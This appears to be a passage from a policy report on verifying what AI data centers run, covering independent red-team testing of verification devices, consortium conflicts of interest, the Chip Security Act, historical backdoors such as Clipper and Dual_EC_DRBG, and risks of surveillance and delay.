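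Some kinds of verification make a data center more secure. Aarne treats verifiability as a security property, since an operator also benefits from knowing that its chips are genuine and up to date. Proof of which model is running can help a lab detect tampering by its own staff. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, Anthropic has publicly committed to developing a prototype that would sign a model's outputs to tie them to specific weights.

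Designers can also limit what a device can leak. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* does this with optical splitters. Open sensor designs would let the prover check that the sensors send out no more than both sides agreed to. Another approach avoids new hardware inside the servers, for instance by testing whether a machine's memory has room for undeclared work.

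The partners can measure the devices' effect on security directly. The red team should try to steal a dummy set of weights from the test cluster before and after the partners install the devices. If the second theft takes half as much effort as the first, the hyperscaler has good grounds to refuse the devices until the builders fix them.

### Judging whether a test was sound

Officials who receive a favorable test report should check how independent the red team was, how much access it had, whether it could publish failures, and whether it attacked the repaired version. Lucid Computing's plan does well on most of these points.

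| Criterion | What a sound test requires | Lucid Computing's testbed |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | The builder cannot choose the attacks, see the plan or stop the test | The host institute controls the test plan, which Lucid Computing does not review in advance |
| Access | The red team has the full design and several devices it may open and destroy | The host institute runs the cluster that contains the devices |
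| Publication | The partners agree before testing to publish failures | Yes, including negative findings |
| Retesting | The red team attacks the repaired version and looks for new weaknesses | Repair of serious flaws is a target, with no explicit promise of a second attack |

The red team's independence depends on who pays it as well as on the test plan. A security firm that hopes for more work from the builder may hesitate to embarrass it. The consortium or CAISI should therefore pay the red team directly, with a base fee that does not depend on the result. A bonus for each serious weakness found would give the team a reason to keep looking.

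A red team with too little access will make a device appear more secure than it is. For example, two weeks of attacks over the internet would reveal almost nothing about what a prover who owns the building could do to the device. The team should start with everything such a prover could eventually learn, including the source code, so that it doesn't spend its time rediscovering the design. It does not need the verifier's secret keys or the random choice of samples, because a real prover should not have them either.

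The published report should list failed attacks as well as successful ones, so that readers can see what the team never tried.

Repairs need retesting because they can fail or create new weaknesses. Britain's AI Security Institute could not properly test the repaired safeguards of GPT-5.5. To avoid the same problem, a verification contract should reserve time and money for a second round of testing, and for further rounds after major firmware updates.

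#### How many attempts are enough

A short run of successes proves little. Suppose a device misses 5% of violations, the most that the specification allows. The chance that it would nevertheless catch *n* independent attempts in a row is:

0.95ⁿ

A red team would need to see the device catch 59 attempts in a row before it could say with 95% confidence that the device misses no more than 5% of such attempts. A device that misses 5% would have a less than 5% chance of catching all 59. Ten catches in a row would be too few, because that device would catch all ten about 60% of the time.

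False alarms take longer to measure. The specification allows one a year on an honest cluster. If alarms occur at random at that rate, the chance of seeing none in three years is about 5%, so the partners would need three years of honest operation without an alarm to reach the same confidence. Twelve similar clusters running under realistic conditions could provide that much evidence in three months.

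These calculations treat the attempts as a random sample, but a state would choose its method. Suppose a network tap catches 99 of 100 attempts, and the hundredth uses a trick that works every time. The measured detection rate would be 99%, but a prover who knew the trick would never be caught. Officials should therefore ask to see each successful attack separately and have the red team repeat it. A high average detection rate should not be enough for approval while a repeatable attack still works.

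## Risks of the collaboration and safeguards against them

The partnership itself creates risks that testing a device will not reveal. Some members will have to obey the rules that the technology enforces, and some compete with one another. If a company persuades its partners to drop an expensive requirement before the tests begin, a red team looking for flaws in the device will not notice. A rival state may also refuse a sound device because of who paid for it.

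### Partners who shape the result

Companies can steer the research without lying. CAISI has few people who can dispute an engineer's claim that a requirement is impractical, so a lab can get a looser threshold by calling the strict one unworkable. A chip designer can block a design by indefinitely delaying the firmware update it needs, which only the designer can sign. Donors choose which projects to fund, and some own shares in AI companies.

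The dispute over the Chip Security Act, a US bill on verifying the location of exported AI chips, shows how much officials depend on what a manufacturer tells them. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, later said that Nvidia staff had responded in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). Nvidia never put this in writing and did not confirm Foster's account, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), so the evidence is the recollection of one politician who supports the bill. Even so, Congress had to judge whether the requirements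 were feasible without a public statement from the company that knew most about the question.

The Chip Security Act became weaker as it moved through the House. The House Rules Committee's marked-up text from July 2025, *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), extends the deadline from 180 days to one year and replaces a requirement that chips be "outfitted with" location verification with the vaguer "secured by". The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026 did not force companies to build in tracking technology and accepted existing security practices, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). This does not prove that chip companies wrote the changes, and legislators may have had good reasons for them. A verification specification could become weaker in the same way, and nobody would know afterwards who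 had asked for which changes.

An early sign of trouble is a partner who objects in meetings but will not put the objection in writing. Another is a chip designer that delivers firmware to its customers on time but to the project months late. The partners should require anyone who calls a requirement infeasible to submit written reasons under an engineer's name, so that CAISI can test them on its own hardware. If no reasons arrive within a month, the requirement should stand. Everyone who votes on the specification or on grants, including donors, should also declare any shares in AI companies.

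The auditing institute AVERI offers a model for handling funding from AI developers. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher who helped write the field's 2020 founding paper, describes it in *The Launch of AVERI* as a nonprofit that wants outside auditing of frontier AI to become effective and universal. According to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026), AVERI accepts API credits from frontier developers, which pay for use of their models, but takes no cash from them. This policy is sensible because auditors need to use the models, but staff whose salaries depended on a lab's donations might soften a report to protect their jobs.

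ARC Prize, which tests AI systems on reasoning puzzles, accepts donations from AI labs. All its lab donors have agreed to its standard testing policy. ARC Prize says the money has no influence on its testing, but outsiders have to trust it on this, while AVERI's rule removes much of the temptation to let funding affect the results.

AVERI's rule limits its funding. AllMind reports that AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff over two years (the full amount is about $464,000 per person per year). Any large lab could have paid the missing $5.5 million. The rule also leaves some financial interests in place. According to The Decoder, part of the money came from employees of AI companies. Such employees often own shares in their employers. AllMind also lists the AI Underwriting Company among AVERI's donors, and that company could gain business if insurers began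 to require audits.

Copying this rule would protect AIVEC less, because its largest contribution would be hardware. A company that lends a $30 million cluster has more influence than one that donates $1 million in cash, but a ban on cash would stop only the donation. The partners could also bar any company from supplying more than a third of the hardware, though this would be hard to arrange at first, when perhaps only one hyperscaler is willing to lend any. Funding rules also can't make a chip designer sign firmware. The best protection against a refusal is to choose devices that work without changes to the chip, such as network taps, wherever they meet the specification.

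### Leaked secrets and advantages for large companies

An engineer from one lab who spends a year fixing a network tap in a competitor's cluster will learn how that cluster works, even if nobody copies a file. Members also hear about the common design before outsiders, so they can file patents on it or adapt their products to it first. They can also write the specification around hardware they already own.

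AI verification is too young to have a well-documented dispute over patents that a participant failed to disclose, but computer memory has one. In the early 1990s Rambus, a company that designs memory technology, attended meetings of JEDEC, where manufacturers agree on memory standards. It left in 1996 and later demanded royalties from companies that followed those standards. The US Federal Trade Commission ruled in 2006 that Rambus had deceived the other members by hiding its patents and patent applications. A federal appeals court overturned the ruling in 2008 because the commission had not proved that the deception harmed competition in the way the law requires. A clear disclosure rule might have prevented the dispute, which kept the other members in court for years.

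Small companies may suffer even if every member behaves well, because much of the cost of compliance is the same for companies of any size. For example, under American export rules from November 2026, companies now need a licence to export advanced chips to five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore. A vice president of International Computer Concepts, an Illinois firm with a base in Malaysia, supported extra safeguards but said in an interview that honest customers who had already passed background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance" (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

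Verification could place a proportionally heavier burden on small operators. Suppose that the devices, record-keeping and staff cost an operator $2 million, whatever the size of its cluster. That would add 0.2% to the cost of a $1 billion cluster and 20% to the cost of a $10 million one. Exempting small clusters would help, but an operator could then evade verification by spreading its work across many of them, so the exemption should depend on how many chips an operator has in total.

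The partners should be suspicious if only one manufacturer's hardware can pass the tests, or if small operators stop commenting on drafts. They should also be suspicious if nobody will publish what a device costs, because outsiders then cannot tell whether they could afford to comply.

To protect secrets, the nonprofit's own engineers should do the work inside each company's cluster, so that no competitor's staff need to enter. When members join, they should agree to licence terms and disclose relevant patents and patent applications. To protect smaller rivals, the consortium should test every specification on at least two makes of chip and in one small operator's data center. It should then publish the design with a parts list, so that companies outside the consortium can also build the device.

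Engineers will remember what they have seen despite these safeguards, and people in this field change employers often. The nonprofit's staff would also know more about the industry's clusters than anyone else, which would make them an obvious target for hackers and recruiters. A small operator with a seat on the consortium may have no engineer to send to its meetings.

### Technology that foreign governments do not trust

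A government that helps build a verification device could hide in it a way to read the other side's secrets or fake results. Tests can find such a back door but cannot prove there is none, so a rival has to consider who built the device. This is awkward for CAISI because its parent agency, NIST, played a part in two well-known failures of trust.

#### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced Clipper, an encryption chip for telephones that the National Security Agency (NSA) had designed. Each chip had its own key, and the government would keep a copy of it, half at NIST and half at the Treasury. Investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves and listen to the calls. AT&T agreed to put the chip in a secure telephone. The encryption method was secret, so buyers had to trust the NSA's assurance that it was secure.

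The following year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's own Bell Labs, found a way to use the encryption without giving the government access. Each call carried a block of data identifying the key investigators would need to request, and the receiving chip checked this block with a 16-bit checksum. Such a checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so a computer could try random blocks until one passed. Hardly anyone outside government bought the telephones, and the plan had been abandoned by 1996.

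#### The Dual_EC_DRBG standard

Dual_EC_DRBG is a method for generating the random numbers from which computers make encryption keys. NIST included it in a standard in 2006. The generator holds a secret number *s* and uses two fixed points on a mathematical curve, *P* and *Q*. At each step it outputs most of the value *sQ* and keeps *sP* as its next secret. This is safe only if nobody knows how *P* and *Q* are related. Anyone who knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ* can take the output and calculate:

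*d* × *sQ* = *s* × *dQ* = *sP*

The result is the generator's next secret, which determines everything it outputs afterwards. The generator omits 16 bits of each value, but an attacker can try all 65,536 possibilities.

In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed publicly that whoever had chosen *P* and *Q* could know such a number. Six years later The New York Times reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA appeared to have engineered the weakness. Reuters then reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make the generator the default in its software. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products. In 2013 NIST told people to stop using the generator, and in 2014 it removed the generator from its guidance.

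Clipper failed partly because its method was secret. Dual_EC_DRBG was public, and experts pointed out the problem within about a year, but nobody with the power to withdraw the standard acted. A verification partnership therefore has to publish its designs and give outsiders a way to force a decision when they find something suspicious.

#### The dispute over AI chips

Senators and representatives introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Two months later, the White House's AI Action Plan called on the government to explore location checks on advanced chips, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Soon afterwards, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over "serious security issues" in the H20, a chip Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. According to *Nvidia warns of disaster*, the regulator claimed that American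 AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could track their location and be shut down remotely.

Nvidia has denied more than once that its GPUs contain backdoors, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia also urged American policymakers not to require such features. It called a built-in control "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and cited the Clipper chip as proof that government backdoors destroy users' confidence. It did not object to optional software that the customer controls. Nvidia has an obvious commercial interest in this argument, but the history of Clipper supports it.

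The act is now close to becoming law. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* quotes unnamed people as saying that by early December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defense bill. Congress still has to pass that bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century. The Commerce Department would then require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Inspections and sworn statements could be enough, according to Infobae, and the act would not let anyone switch a chip off. But Foster plans to propose next year that every advanced processor verify a licence before it connects, which would be much closer to what the Chinese regulator alleged.

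An ordinary network tap has no such switch, but officials in Beijing may still see it as part of the same program. IFP adds to the problem by supporting both the Chip Security Act and AIVEC. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, the IFP report that proposes AIVEC, also recommends that intelligence agencies develop "unilateral means of AI compute monitoring". The same agencies would attack the pilot data center to find its weaknesses. Each proposal is reasonable on its own, but a Chinese engineer who read all of them might suspect that the agencies would keep one of those weaknesses for their own use.

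#### When to involve the other side

Two episodes from nuclear arms control help to test the view of IFP that a quick start matters more than early foreign support.

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but they disagreed for years about how to measure the explosions. The Americans favoured CORRTEX, a system from Los Alamos that uses a cable buried near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and the size of the explosion can be calculated from how fast the cable is crushed. The Soviets preferred seismographs, which work from far away. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, scientists from both countries measured an American explosion in Nevada and then a Soviet one in Kazakhstan. The treaty took effect in December 1990.

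The history of CORRTEX supports IFP's position, because one country built the instrument alone and its rival accepted it after trying it out. But the two sides could also compare CORRTEX's result with a separate measurement of the same explosion, and most AI verification devices cannot be checked in this way.

In 2007 the United Kingdom and Norway began studying together how a country without nuclear weapons could help confirm that another was dismantling its warheads. They designed an "information barrier", a detector that measures the radiation from a closed container and shows only a green or a red light. Engineers from both countries developed it jointly, because the warhead's owner has to be sure that the device reveals nothing else and the inspector has to be sure that the light is accurate. In a 2009 exercise, Norwegians played the nuclear power and Britons played the inspectors, with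 a radioactive cobalt source in place of a warhead.

A device that reads a cluster's traffic and sends the verifier only hashes is more like the information barrier than CORRTEX, because it handles the prover's secrets and the verifier cannot easily check its output by other means. This is a reason to design it jointly. But the British and Norwegians who developed the information barrier together were allies, the work took years, and no disarmament treaty has used their device. The partners could therefore start without China, but publish the design before building the device and invite Chinese engineers to examine the first one before anyone orders more.

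#### What Washington and Beijing have said

The US and Chinese governments did not mention verification in the September announcements of their AI dialogue quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Sharing test methods is useful, but it does not let either side check what the other is running.

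Specialists interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected a system for reporting incidents and little more. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge said that each country would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Even this arrangement raises a verification problem, since neither state would know whether the other had reported everything. The dialogue could start with that problem, which is much smaller than checking a data center.

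#### Signs, safeguards and their limits

The partners should worry as soon as they find a number, key or component that nobody can account for, as NIST should have worried about the choice of *P* and *Q*. Another bad sign is when a rival country's engineers ask only who made the device and never how it works, because their government may already have decided to refuse it.

The partners should explain publicly how they chose every fixed value, or have both states generate it together, as the states do with the fingerprinting gateway's random numbers. Each state should be able to manufacture its own copies of the device. Intelligence agencies should attack the design but not help write it. The device should not be able to shut down a chip, and its data should never go to officials who enforce export controls.

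If the verifier supplies the devices, the prover should choose some at random and take them apart. This works well if every device has a back door, but if the verifier has tampered with only one device in ten, a prover who dismantles one has a 10% chance of finding the tampering. A state may also claim to distrust a device that its own experts consider sound, as a convenient way to avoid the agreement.

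### Tools turned to surveillance or control

A system that can show what a rival's data center is doing will interest people outside the agreement. Police may want its records of customers' requests. A spy agency may want to add a sensor to a building it could not otherwise enter, and a supplier may want to know which customers are running out of capacity.

Arms control verification has been used for spying. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) searched Iraq for banned weapons and installed monitoring equipment at suspect sites. In March 1999, The Washington Post reported that American intelligence had used UNSCOM's remote monitoring system to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military without UNSCOM's knowledge. The inspectors had left Iraq the previous December, and the revelations made their return even harder. UNSCOM had relied heavily on staff lent by governments,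 but when the UN created a successor, it employed the inspectors itself.

A recent example from the AI industry is Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's software for monitoring chips. When Nvidia presented it in December 2025, the software was optional and sent measurements from each machine to an outside cloud service. Customers could use it to monitor how busy their chips were and to find failing parts. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies that mainly rent out AI chips, to use the software. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, Nvidia will be able to verify the identity and location of their chips during inspections by the Commerce Department's export control bureau.

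A maintenance tool became a condition of doing business with Nvidia within a year, and the customers had little say. The vice president at International Computer Concepts told Martin that his firm would adopt the software if that helped customers get approval for chips. Nvidia has not published any enforcement procedure or penalty, so customers can't tell what would happen if they refused. Preventing smuggling is a legitimate purpose, and there is no evidence that Nvidia has misused the data, but a supplier with such a tool could in principle see which customers were about to need more chips and raise its prices.

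A verification system is drifting in this direction if an update makes it collect data that it doesn't need to verify the claim. Verifying the inference-only claim, for example, does not require a user's name or a chip's exact position. Changes in who receives the data are just as important, particularly if the new recipient is a law enforcement agency or a company's sales department.

The best safeguards are technical. A device that can send only hashes is of little use for eavesdropping, whatever its owner intends. Both the prover and the verifier should have to sign any change to its software, and the people who install it should be employed by the verification body, as the UN's later inspectors were. Governments often lend experts to young organisations, so this employment rule would limit one of CAISI's easier ways of finding staff.

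The stored records need a limit as well. In the fingerprinting example, a year of the prover's outgoing data came to about 1,260 petabytes. Those data include the model's answers to its users, and a court or the police could demand them. If the verifier collects records every 30 days and finishes its analysis within two weeks, the prover could delete the data after 44 days:

1,260 × 44 ÷ 365 ≈ 152 petabytes

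That leaves about an eighth as much private material for anyone to seize. But a verifier who becomes suspicious in June could no longer check what happened in March. The agreement could let a verifier who gives a reason order the prover to keep particular records for longer.

These measures give users less protection from their own government. The prover state controls the building and the original data, and it can pass a law that overrides the deletion rule. Citizens and customers in that state would have to rely on their courts.

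### Partners who leave and rules that wait

Companies join a voluntary project when it suits them. A lab may want to appear responsible before it sells shares, and a chip designer may hope to avoid a stricter law. Once that reason disappears, the company is spending money on cooperation for little benefit. The project can also delay regulation, because a company that opposes a rule can argue that Congress should wait for the research to finish.

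Nvidia's position on tracking has changed quickly. In August 2025 it defended optional software under the customer's control, and by November 2026 it was making that software compulsory for some customers. Between those dates, the US government began investigating one of Nvidia's customers for suspected smuggling, and Nvidia's chief executive was about to face questions in the Senate. Supporters of tracking welcomed the change, but because Nvidia made it under pressure, the company may reverse it when the pressure ends.

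The trade associations' response to the Chip Security Act is an example of delay. According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the act, they insisted that the technology be "validated at a global deployment scale" before the act took effect. The group also points out that Nvidia had called software-based location checks technically feasible and that prototypes already worked on H100 chips. Large deployments do fail in ways that prototypes don't, so the associations' concern had some basis. But a system can't be validated at that scale without being deployed, and global deployment was unlikely without the act they opposed.

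#### The case for doing the research anyway

Supporters of verification research answer that it will have cost governments a few million dollars if they never want an agreement, and that the technology will be ready if they suddenly want one. IFP's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* describes all its proposals as "low-regret".

A rough calculation shows what this argument depends on. Let *p* be the probability that governments will want the technology, *V* the value of having it ready, and *C* the cost of the research. Let *q* be the probability that the research delays a useful rule, and *D* the harm from that delay. The research is worthwhile if:

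*p* × *V* > *C* + *q* × *D*

Suppose the research costs $30 million and having the technology ready would be worth $3 billion if governments want it. Without any risk of delay, the research is worth doing if the chance that they will want it exceeds 1%. If the research also has a 10% chance of delaying a rule, and the delay would do $1 billion of harm, the expected cost rises to $130 million and the chance that governments will want the technology has to exceed 4.3%. These figures are only illustrative, but they suggest that the possible delay can matter more than the research budget, and that the research is still worth doing unless an agreement is very unlikely or a harmful delay very likely.

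#### Keeping partners and deadlines

A company that is losing interest tends to send junior staff to meetings and stop updating the hardware it has lent. A delay is probably deliberate if opponents ask for another study after each successful test, or if they refuse to say what number would satisfy them.

Notice periods and lasting licences limit the damage when a company leaves. The partners should also keep complete design files and build instructions outside any member's control. Once a year, engineers from a second company should try to build the device from those files. If they cannot, the project depends on the first company more than its managers realised.

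To prevent research from postponing rules, legislators can separate the rules that need new technology from those that do not. A register of AI chips could start before anyone has finished a network tap. For a rule that does need new technology, the law can set a deadline and a fallback. For instance, it could require operators to admit human inspectors if no approved device exists by the end of 2028. Companies would then have a reason to finish the device. The July 2025 draft of the Chip Security Act instead required location checks with techniques that were "feasible and appropriate" on the day the act became law, so that nobody could demand a better technique first.

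Officials without their own experts would still have to ask the chip designer what is feasible. The version of the act that the House committee approved also let the Commerce Secretary waive some requirements that might harm American competitiveness. A strict fallback could also be unfair, because it would punish honest operators if the engineers failed.

Congress could also make participation compulsory. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues for this where the possible harm is catastrophic, including harm from AI systems that improve themselves, and prefers voluntary schemes for lesser harms. Fathom is an advocacy group and one of AVERI's donors, so it has invested in the approach it promotes. A legal duty would keep American labs and chip designers in the collaboration, but it could not make their engineers cooperate fully. It also could not bind Huawei, whose cooperation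 the inference-only agreement would need if China's clusters ran on Huawei's chips.
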